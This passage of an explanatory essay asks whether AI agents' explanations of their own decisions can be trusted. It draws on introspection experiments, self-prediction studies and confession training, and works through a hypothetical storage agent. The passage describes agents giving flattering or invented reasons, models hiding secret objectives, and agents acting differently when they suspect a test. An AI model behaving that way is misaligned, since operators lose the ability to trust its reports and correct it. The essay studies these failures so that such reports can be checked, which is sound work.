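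The model may not have consulted an intention. The vector was applied to the sentence's tokens, so it may have made the sentence seem to be about bread. When asked whether it meant to say "bread", the model could have judged that bread was a natural response to that sentence. Lindsey accepts that the model could be using anything from the raw input to a late representation of what it was about to say. The experiment shows that the earlier state matters, but it doesn't show that the model remembers a decision.

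People make a similar mistake. In the best-known experiment on choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most swaps went unnoticed, and people readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the wrong face had. Claude does better in one respect, because it usually disowns the forced word unless someone has altered its activations.

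The storage agent could correctly confirm, from its own internal state, that it had meant to archive batch 2 and still make up the reason. It produced the archive command itself, so its earlier state would probably fit that command whether the retention policy or the permission error had led to it. Lindsey's experiment also covers only a single word from one turn earlier, whereas an agent may report on a decision tens of thousands of tokens after making it.

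### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", and found that the model did not say yes more often.

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B's apparent detection of injections was only a general push towards yes. The paper compared the model's scores for "YES" and "NO", a more sensitive measure than waiting for its answer to change. With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the injection raised the score for "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when the model was asked about injections and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts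 had a correlation of 0.999.

A count of answers can miss such a push. If $d$ is the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", and those are the only options, the probability of "YES" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 4 on two questions, with these invented starting points:

| Question | $d$ before | Chance of "YES" before | $d$ after | Chance of "YES" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
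| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.005% | −6 | 0.25% |
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −3 | 5% | 1 | 73% |

The push is the same for both questions, but a researcher who counted answers would see almost no effect on the first and a large effect on the second.

The essay *Introspection or entropy?* applies this argument to 14 open models. On average, injections moved answers to the detection question no further towards "YES" than answers to factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. The essay argues that injections make a model less certain, so answers that are normally a confident "no" move towards "yes", and those that are normally a confident "yes" tend to move towards "no". Once the model has said that it detects a thought, the still-active vector makes the concept's name a likely next word. In a further test, the author injected one concept and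 asked about another. Asking about "oceans" produced about the same shift whether the injected concept was "oceans" or "masquerades", and none of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

The author acknowledges that the evidence is uneven. When the question was changed to "Was this a control trial?", some models moved in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The author claims only that concept injection is a poor way to show introspection, not that these models can't introspect at all.

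A researcher on *Latent introspection* (2026) replied in a comment that the essay's experiment left the injection on while the model answered. That adds noise to the scores and makes it impossible to tell whether the model recognised the concept or the injection simply pushed it towards the word. The experiment in *Latent introspection* injects a concept early in the conversation and switches the injection off before the answer, so any correct identification must rely on what the model stored earlier. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Qwen-32B detected 0.3% of injections in that experiment by default, but 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how such introspection could work.

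Lederman and Mahowald found evidence both for and against the model's ability to detect injections. Switching the injection off before the answer hardly changed how often Qwen3-235B claimed a detection, so the detection doesn't depend on the vector still being active. On plain factual questions, injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no", which is the opposite of what the entropy theory predicts. But at many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it claimed to have received an injection itself more often than either. Some detection seems to remain after these controls, at certain layers of large models, but at much lower rates than the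 headline figures.

Hahami and colleagues also found a more limited ability in Llama-3.1-8B that a push towards "yes" can't explain. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model picked out the right sentence up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). The model lost both abilities when the injection came after about layer 10 of its 32. The most successful attempt to steer this model between conflicting instructions, by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, acted at layer 12. Llama may therefore be unable to detect changes in the layers where such a conflict is decided, though nobody has tested this directly.

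### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald also examined the models' wrong guesses. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, with no clear connection to the planted concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but have to guess what it was.

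They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) argument that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and give a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, people chose between identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as the reason, and the reasons they did give were sincere but wrong. A storage agent with the same limitation might detect that something had interfered with its plan, then blame the retention policy because a policy is a common default explanation for stopping.

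*Introspection or entropy?* and Lederman and Mahowald disagree partly about what counts as introspection. The essay treats a model's failure to tell "oceans" from "masquerades" as a failure to introspect. Lederman and Mahowald consider detecting a disturbance a kind of introspection, even if the model can't identify it. An operator needs more than detection, because the storage agent's sentence names a particular conflict.

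Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect injections specifically. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed the original test, but they often labelled these trials as injections. Even when manipulation through the prompt was a separate answer option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. They may be detecting only that something is odd, which they could do from the text as easily as from the activations.

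Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models reported on a conflict between a fact they knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a prompt that contradicted it, for example by naming Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly each belief was represented inside the model, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group after seeing 30 examples. When predicting the strength of its own belief, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A simple classifier that saw only the initial vectors for words such as "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 57%, respectively. The classifier probably learned from more examples, so the comparison wasn't even, but it does show that much of the answer can be predicted from the words alone. A storage agent asked whether its goal or its policy influenced it more might likewise answer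 from the wording.

The best reply to the sceptics comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which traced part of the process inside Gemma-3-27B. By default, "gate" features promote the answer "No". An injection activates many weaker features, which suppress the gates and allow the answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gate features to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. For some pairs of concepts, the model also reported a detection both when the researchers added the difference between the two concept vectors and when they added its exact opposite. A single direction that promotes "Yes" can't explain this, but the entropy theory might, since adding either vector could make the model less confident in "No".

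This shows that detection depends on more than the last step of choosing a word. But Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, and this result doesn't provide it. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large could pass the same tests. Gemma's mechanism is more elaborate than that, but it may still signal to the rest of the model only that something is wrong.

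Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found even less. None of eight open models did better than chance at reporting whether their computation had been altered. Ferrara compared real interventions with sham ones and with random changes of similar impact, and checked the models' answers against those of an observer who saw only the visible output. The models did contain the information needed to answer correctly. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without one.

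### Training models to report disturbances

Some of that silence comes from training. Gemma-3-27B, when trained only to predict text, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The ability to tell the difference appeared later in training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, it emerged when training began to compare preferred answers with rejected ones. But the same stage may also teach models to deny having thoughts. Suppressing the direction behind Gemma's refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also caused some false alarms. So a model's denial is weak evidence that it wasn't influenced.

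The researchers also trained a single vector that stays switched on in Gemma and encourages accurate reports. On concepts that weren't in the training data, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, without adding false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises work by Rivera and Africa (2026), who instead trained small additions to the models' weights. Their best results on new concepts were 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming, with no false alarms, though the training weakened the models' refusals.

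It isn't clear how much of this would help with the storage agent. Singh and colleagues leave trained models out of their tests because the training may supply a mechanism specific to the task. A model can learn to recognise the marks left by an artificial vector but still fail to recognise a naturally arising conflict between a cost target and a policy.

### Reporting a trade-off

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested reports closer to the storage agent's, in an experiment that Lindsey discusses, as do Singh and colleagues. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly chosen weights for their features. For example, a model might learn to count a flat's floor area 2.3 times as much as its natural light. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the models, in a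 new conversation, how much weight they gave each feature.

Across 100 kinds of choice with five features each, the correlation between the reported and the learned weights was about 0.5. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge, and they had no record of their own choices to consult. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports for some kinds of choice. On other kinds, the correlation rose to about 0.75, so the reports accounted for about 56% of the variation in the weights, up from about 25%. The models also got better at reporting weights that nobody had deliberately taught them, so they had learned to do more than recite their earlier training.

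The models may have observed the weights they used in making a choice and reported them. Alternatively, the first round of training may have taught them both a habit of favouring floor area and a stored fact such as "I care most about floor area". In that case the report would be true, but the decision process wouldn't have caused it. Plunkett and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right.

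A stored fact about an agent's priorities would still be useful to an operator, because it could reveal that the agent generally puts retention well ahead of cost. But it wouldn't show that this priority caused the switch to archiving, just as a person's honest claim to be careful doesn't explain why they stopped at a particular junction. The experiment also concerned preferences that can be traded against each other, whereas a retention policy is supposed to rule some actions out.

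### Testing the storage agent's access

Lindsey's design can be adapted to the storage agent if the investigator has found a conflict trace. The investigator replays the run, weakens the trace between the permission error and the archive command, and then switches the intervention off. The archive command stays in the record, so the visible text is the same as before. The model then writes its report many times. A second model, which sees only the transcript, writes reports too. Suppose these are the results:

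| Who wrote the report | Reports blaming the conflict |
|---|---|
| Storage agent, trace intact | 43 of 50 |
| Storage agent, trace weakened | 40 of 50 |
| Second model, transcript only | 41 of 50 |

In these invented numbers, the agent names the conflict as its reason almost as often when the trace is weak, and no more often than a stranger does. The first two rows differ by 6 points (95% interval about −9 to 21), so the internal state may still make a small contribution, but most of the agent's reports evidently don't depend on it. If weakening the trace had instead reduced the count to 15, the reports would depend on the state.

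Such a fall could also occur because the intervention damaged the model's understanding of the policy. The investigator can check this as Lindsey did, by having the model copy out the policy while the trace is weak. Intervening with random directions of the same strength should leave the reports unchanged.

The last check is based on the confusion between "oceans" and "masquerades". The investigator plants a different conflict at the same point, such as one between the cost target and a privacy rule also in the prompt. An agent with access to the content of its state should start to mention privacy. If it keeps blaming retention, it can have observed at most that there was some conflict.

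## How much trust an unchecked report earns

An operator who rents the storage agent's model and saved only its final message can't replay the run, probe the activations or repeat the decision. The operator has only the agent's statement, "I stopped deleting because the cost target conflicted with the retention policy," and must decide how much to believe it, perhaps before giving the agent another set of volumes to clean up.

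### A sentence that fits both cases

A report supports a claim only so far as the agent is likelier to make the report when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

Here "true" means that the conflict caused the switch to archiving. Suppose the operator starts at even odds and, to use invented rates, agents in this position cite the policy in 80% of cases where it was the cause and 60% of cases where it wasn't. The ratio is 4 to 3, so when an agent cites the policy, the operator's belief that the report is true should rise from 50% to 57%.

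The second rate is high because citing a policy is a stock excuse that makes the agent look obedient. The agent could just as easily write "A command failed, so I tried another," but that explanation is less flattering.

The result depends heavily on that second rate:

| Share of false cases in which the agent cites the policy | Belief after the report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 73% |
| 60% | 57% |
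| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |

Without checks, nobody knows which row applies, but that alone doesn't make the report worthless. An operator who thought all five rows equally likely would use their average, 54%, and end up at 60%. However, the operator has reason to expect one of the lower rows, because the sentence is so fluent and flattering in the false cases.

Asking the agent again doesn't help much. Ten independent answers that each multiplied the odds by 4/3 would raise belief in the report from 50% to about 95%. But the same habit may produce all ten answers, in which case the later ones add almost nothing.

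A report can deserve more trust when it makes the agent look bad. Suppose the agent had written that it never checked the owners and tried archiving only because the delete command failed. If agents write this in 30% of the cases where it is true and 3% of the cases where it is false, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises a 50% probability that the report is true to about 91%. This advantage disappears if a model has learned to apologise whenever something goes wrong.

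### What one re-run adds

Now suppose the operator can re-run the decision without the policy. Say the re-run confirms the policy's role in 70% of true cases and 10% of false ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 7 and a failure divides them by 3:

| Evidence | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| Report alone | 57% |
| Report and a passed re-run | 90% |
| Report and a failed re-run | 31% |
| Passed re-run, no report | 88% |
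| Failed re-run, no report | 25% |

Nearly all the evidence about whether the agent's account is true comes from the re-run. In the invented re-runs of the storage agent, the policy made no clear difference once the delete command had failed. That counts as a failed check, so belief in the account should fall to about 31%. The full counts contain more information than a pass or a fail, and they pointed to a 7% to 29% chance that the account was true.

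Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. This means that, among false cases, the re-run must be no more likely to pass when the agent has cited the policy than when it hasn't. A long, emphatic policy could break this assumption, because agents would be more likely to cite it falsely and removing so much text would be more likely to change their behaviour for unrelated reasons. If the re-run passed in 30% of the false cases where the agent cited such a policy, a pass would raise belief in the claim only to 76%.

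The starting probability matters too. An operator who has seen the permission error in the log might start at 20%. The report would raise that to 25%, and a passed re-run would raise it to 70%.

### Models predicting their own behaviour

Those rates are invented, but researchers have measured how much models' descriptions of themselves vary from model to model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would behave and compared the answers with what the models did. They tested six small to mid-sized models, plus three frontier models both with and without extended reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

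The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy. The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions. In one, for example, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers a question correctly, the user insists on a different answer, and the researchers count how often the model gives in. If a model can predict its own behaviour, its predicted rates should be highest for the subjects in which it gives in most often, so the researchers correlated predicted and measured rates across conditions.

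| What the predictor saw | Whom it was asked about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record on other conditions | Itself | +0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | The model with that record | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |

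More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between the last two rows is within the noise. When the models had seen the test items, their answers correlated 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models apply a theory of how AI assistants behave to themselves.

Models predicted their own behavior poorly even when there was something individual to know. In one evaluation, which resembles the storage agent's situation, the model works for an airline under a policy of about 1,300 words. A customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids, and software counts the forbidden tool calls. By the researchers' rough estimate, nearly all of the measurable variation in this evaluation was specific to each model. Yet models' predictions about themselves had a correlation with their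 actual behavior of only 0.01 when based on a description and 0.11 when based on the test items. This evaluation would be weak evidence alone, because each model's correlation rests on just seven conditions and the items showed only the start of a long conversation.

Models made more favorable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves. The gap was 9 points when models saw the test items. Models also predicted higher exam scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the correlations they had planned to report.

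The frontier models' unaided self-reports were only 0.02 better on the four evaluations used for this comparison, but the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so larger models may still do better.

These experiments tested predictions of behaviour, whereas the storage agent was explaining something it had already done. But its explanation implies a prediction that it would have kept deleting without the conflict, and the study gives good reason to doubt such predictions when a model makes them unaided. The flattering shift probably affects explanations too, although Blandfort and Pawar measured rates and didn't ask for reasons.

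The results are weaker evidence on whether an agent can observe the cause of a decision it has just made. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model represents how often it behaves a certain way across many situations, so the model may have no such state to observe. A recent decision is different because the model computed it while processing the same transcript. Some models can also sometimes detect a concept that researchers have planted in their activations. The study therefore justifies starting with low trust in self-descriptions, but it doesn't show that every explanation of a past action is invented.

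### Explanations that improve prediction

Self-explanations have a practical advantage over every other check because, as Barez and colleagues point out, anyone can get one by asking a follow-up question in an ordinary chat, without access to the model's weights. There is also good evidence that they contain useful information.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict similar ones. For example, a model reads a patient's details, predicts heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for another patient who differs in at most two details. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

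If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so its gain is 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanation made the observer's predictions less accurate.

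Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any plausible explanation were enough, the swap should have made no difference, but in all five families the model's own explanations worked better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write separate reasoning before they answer, so it can't come entirely from a model's access to its hidden reasoning. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a model trained to explain itself described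 its own current behaviour better than a second model described it from outside.

These results suggest that self-explanations are not entirely generic, but the borrowed explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain, depending on the family. Most of the benefit came from a sensible account of how some model might reach that answer, which fits what Blandfort and Pawar found. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results on privileged access mixed and describes a study in which models' judgments of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

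Despite the average gain, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The gain was lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases. A conflict between a goal and a policy is probably closer to the dilemmas, because one answer makes the model look better than the other.

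Explanations may also raise human readers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Persuasive details sometimes led participants to abandon correct predictions. The study was small, so the true gain in accuracy may be larger or zero.

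How much an explanation helps predict a model's answers can also depend on when the model wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small models questions about a text and had another model predict their next answers. Reasoning that the models wrote before answering improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations they wrote afterwards added about 3 to 4. The storage agent also wrote its explanation afterwards. The gap may be specific to this task, because in the other study the later explanations helped the model judges slightly more than the reasoning did.

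The second study also found that the more fluent explanation helped less. A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence in the text added 10 to 17 points, while a language model's rewrite of the selected evidence as one smooth sentence added only about 2.

The positive case shows that explanations are worth reading, and it gives some reason to think the ratio for a typical report is above 1. But it concerns the average of thousands of short classification tasks, so an operator can't use it to tell whether the storage agent's sentence is one of the misleading ones.

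### Training models to confess

If agents flatter themselves, perhaps developers can train them to be honest. OpenAI researchers explored this in *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). Mayne and colleagues cite it among several studies suggesting that training can make models report internal information more accurately.

A separate experiment shows that the approach can work well. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. None of the conversations involved a secret goal.

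The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, each with a hidden objective in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it secret. In one, the model had to book flights for conference visitors only on American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if the model admits most real objectives and seldom admits to one it doesn't have. The original model always denied it and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 on average, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

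By the likelihood argument, this is excellent evidence. If half the cases have a hidden objective, those figures imply that the model confesses to one in about 97% of the cases that have one and about 1% of the cases that don't. A confession is therefore nearly 100 times as likely when there is a hidden objective, and would raise the probability of one from 50% to 99%.

However, the model can read a hidden objective that is written in its prompt. Li and colleagues note that the confessions describe what the model was told to do, whether or not it did so. When they gave the trained model transcripts of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it still identified most of the hidden objectives, though it recovered fewer details. A model that had taken no part in the task could therefore confess for the one that had, which means much of the information it needed was in the transcript.

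In another test, Li and colleagues used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Teaching it to call its answers false, as they were, largely removed the benefit for hidden objectives, but much of the benefit returned when it was taught to call them true, as it apparently believed. The training seems to encourage a model to say what it believes, so the training can't correct a mistaken belief.

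This would help if the storage agent knew that it had archived batch 2 because of the error and was hiding this, but it would do little if the agent had inferred from the transcript that the policy must have been the reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a model that can state its objective, and that it may work differently for objectives acquired in training. The trained model also complied with the system prompt less often when a user contradicted it (61%, down from 72%), which is a drawback for an agent whose policy is in the system prompt.

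Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. After Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour, the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model trained this way predicted its own behaviour no better than other models trained on the same data did.

Training a model to pass a check can also make the check less reliable. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues note in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that many researchers consider it unsafe to train frontier models directly on their written reasoning because this could encourage deception.

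Confession training can still make a report more useful when the main worry is that the agent is lying. An operator should ask the developer how often the trained model confesses to something it didn't do, since that rate determines how far a confession can be trusted.

### Why people get more credit

A manager who asks why an employee stopped deleting files will usually accept the answer, even though psychologists have shown that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. It may therefore seem unfair to require activations and counterfactual re-runs before trusting an agent's answer to the same question.

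After training, the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues' models reported had a correlation of about 0.75 with the ones they acted on. The best figure the researchers found for people, from a different experiment, was about 0.80. If trust depended only on accuracy about one's own preferences, the trained models would deserve nearly as much trust as people do.

When we trust people's explanations, we rely on more than their insight into themselves. A manager has usually seen how an employee's earlier explanations turned out. An employee who invents a reason also risks losing the job, so false explanations are less common and each explanation is better evidence. The storage agent faces no comparable loss. The company that runs it may be accountable for the missing files, which gives the company a reason to check the agent but doesn't directly make the agent's explanation more likely to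 be true.

An operator can give an agent a track record, however. Even if this run is beyond checking, the operator can save complete records of future runs, pick some reports at random and re-run those decisions. Suppose the re-runs have the same invented error rates as before. If a share $\pi$ of the reports is true, the share that pass is

$$0.7\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi) = 0.1 + 0.6\pi$$

If 26 of 50 reports (52%) pass, the estimate of $\pi$ is (0.52 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 70%. The 95% interval is wide, from 47% to 93%, but the same pass rate over 500 reports would narrow it to about 63% to 77%. The operator could then have about 70% confidence in an unchecked report of the same kind, without having to guess the likelihood ratio.

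An agent's record of accurate reports justifies trusting an unchecked report only if that report resembles the checked ones. A record of accurately explaining failed file transfers may mean little when the agent could cite a policy to conceal its real reason. The record also becomes less relevant when the provider updates the model, whereas an employee changes little from month to month. The operator has to check the agent's reasons as well as its actions, because an agent can report its actions accurately for a year while giving the wrong reasons for them. Even the record on actions may cover little, since agents' reports leave out most of what they did.

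The comparison with people therefore supports trusting an agent without looking inside it, as long as someone regularly checks its explanations against its behaviour. A new agent shouldn't get the same trust just because it writes like a careful colleague.

### What the evidence allows

How much belief an operator needs depends on what will happen if the report is false. Suppose acting on a true report brings a benefit $B$ and acting on a false one causes a loss $L$. If doing nothing costs nothing, acting is worthwhile when

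$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{B}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the report is true. The report alone, at 57%, justifies an action only if the possible loss is less than about 1.3 times the benefit. A passed re-run raises that limit to about 9.3 times.

**Debugging** needs very little evidence. An engineer who reads that the retention policy stopped the agent can start by checking the retention labels on batch 2. If the explanation is wrong, the engineer has lost a few minutes and can look at the permission error next. Even a report with a 31% chance of being true may be worth following up if the check is quick and the fix valuable. The engineer should still read the log, which could show sooner why the agent stopped.

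**Routine delegation** means letting the agent handle similar jobs without a person approving each step. Before allowing this, the operator should want a log that matches the report, plus either re-runs that confirm the policy's role or a good track record on similar decisions. Re-runs should include cases where the delete command succeeds, because an agent that stops only when it hits an error will keep deleting when there is none. The operator can also reduce $L$. If the storage system blocks deletion of retained files and every other deletion can be undone, the agent's real reason for stopping matters much less.

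**A claim of safety**, such as "this agent won't delete retained data without approval", needs far more. If wrongly relying on that claim would cost the company a thousand times what it gains from the claim, it would need to be more than 99.9% sure. The storage agent's explanation can't justify that confidence even if it is true, because it concerns one decision after one error.

Testing the behaviour directly is also demanding. To be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than one in 1,000 relevant decisions, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a violation. Those trials would have to resemble real use, and the agent would have to behave the same way when it detected signs of a test. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average, which may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. A developer making such a claim would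 therefore need evidence from both the model's internals and its behaviour, and safeguards that still work if the agent's account of itself is wrong.
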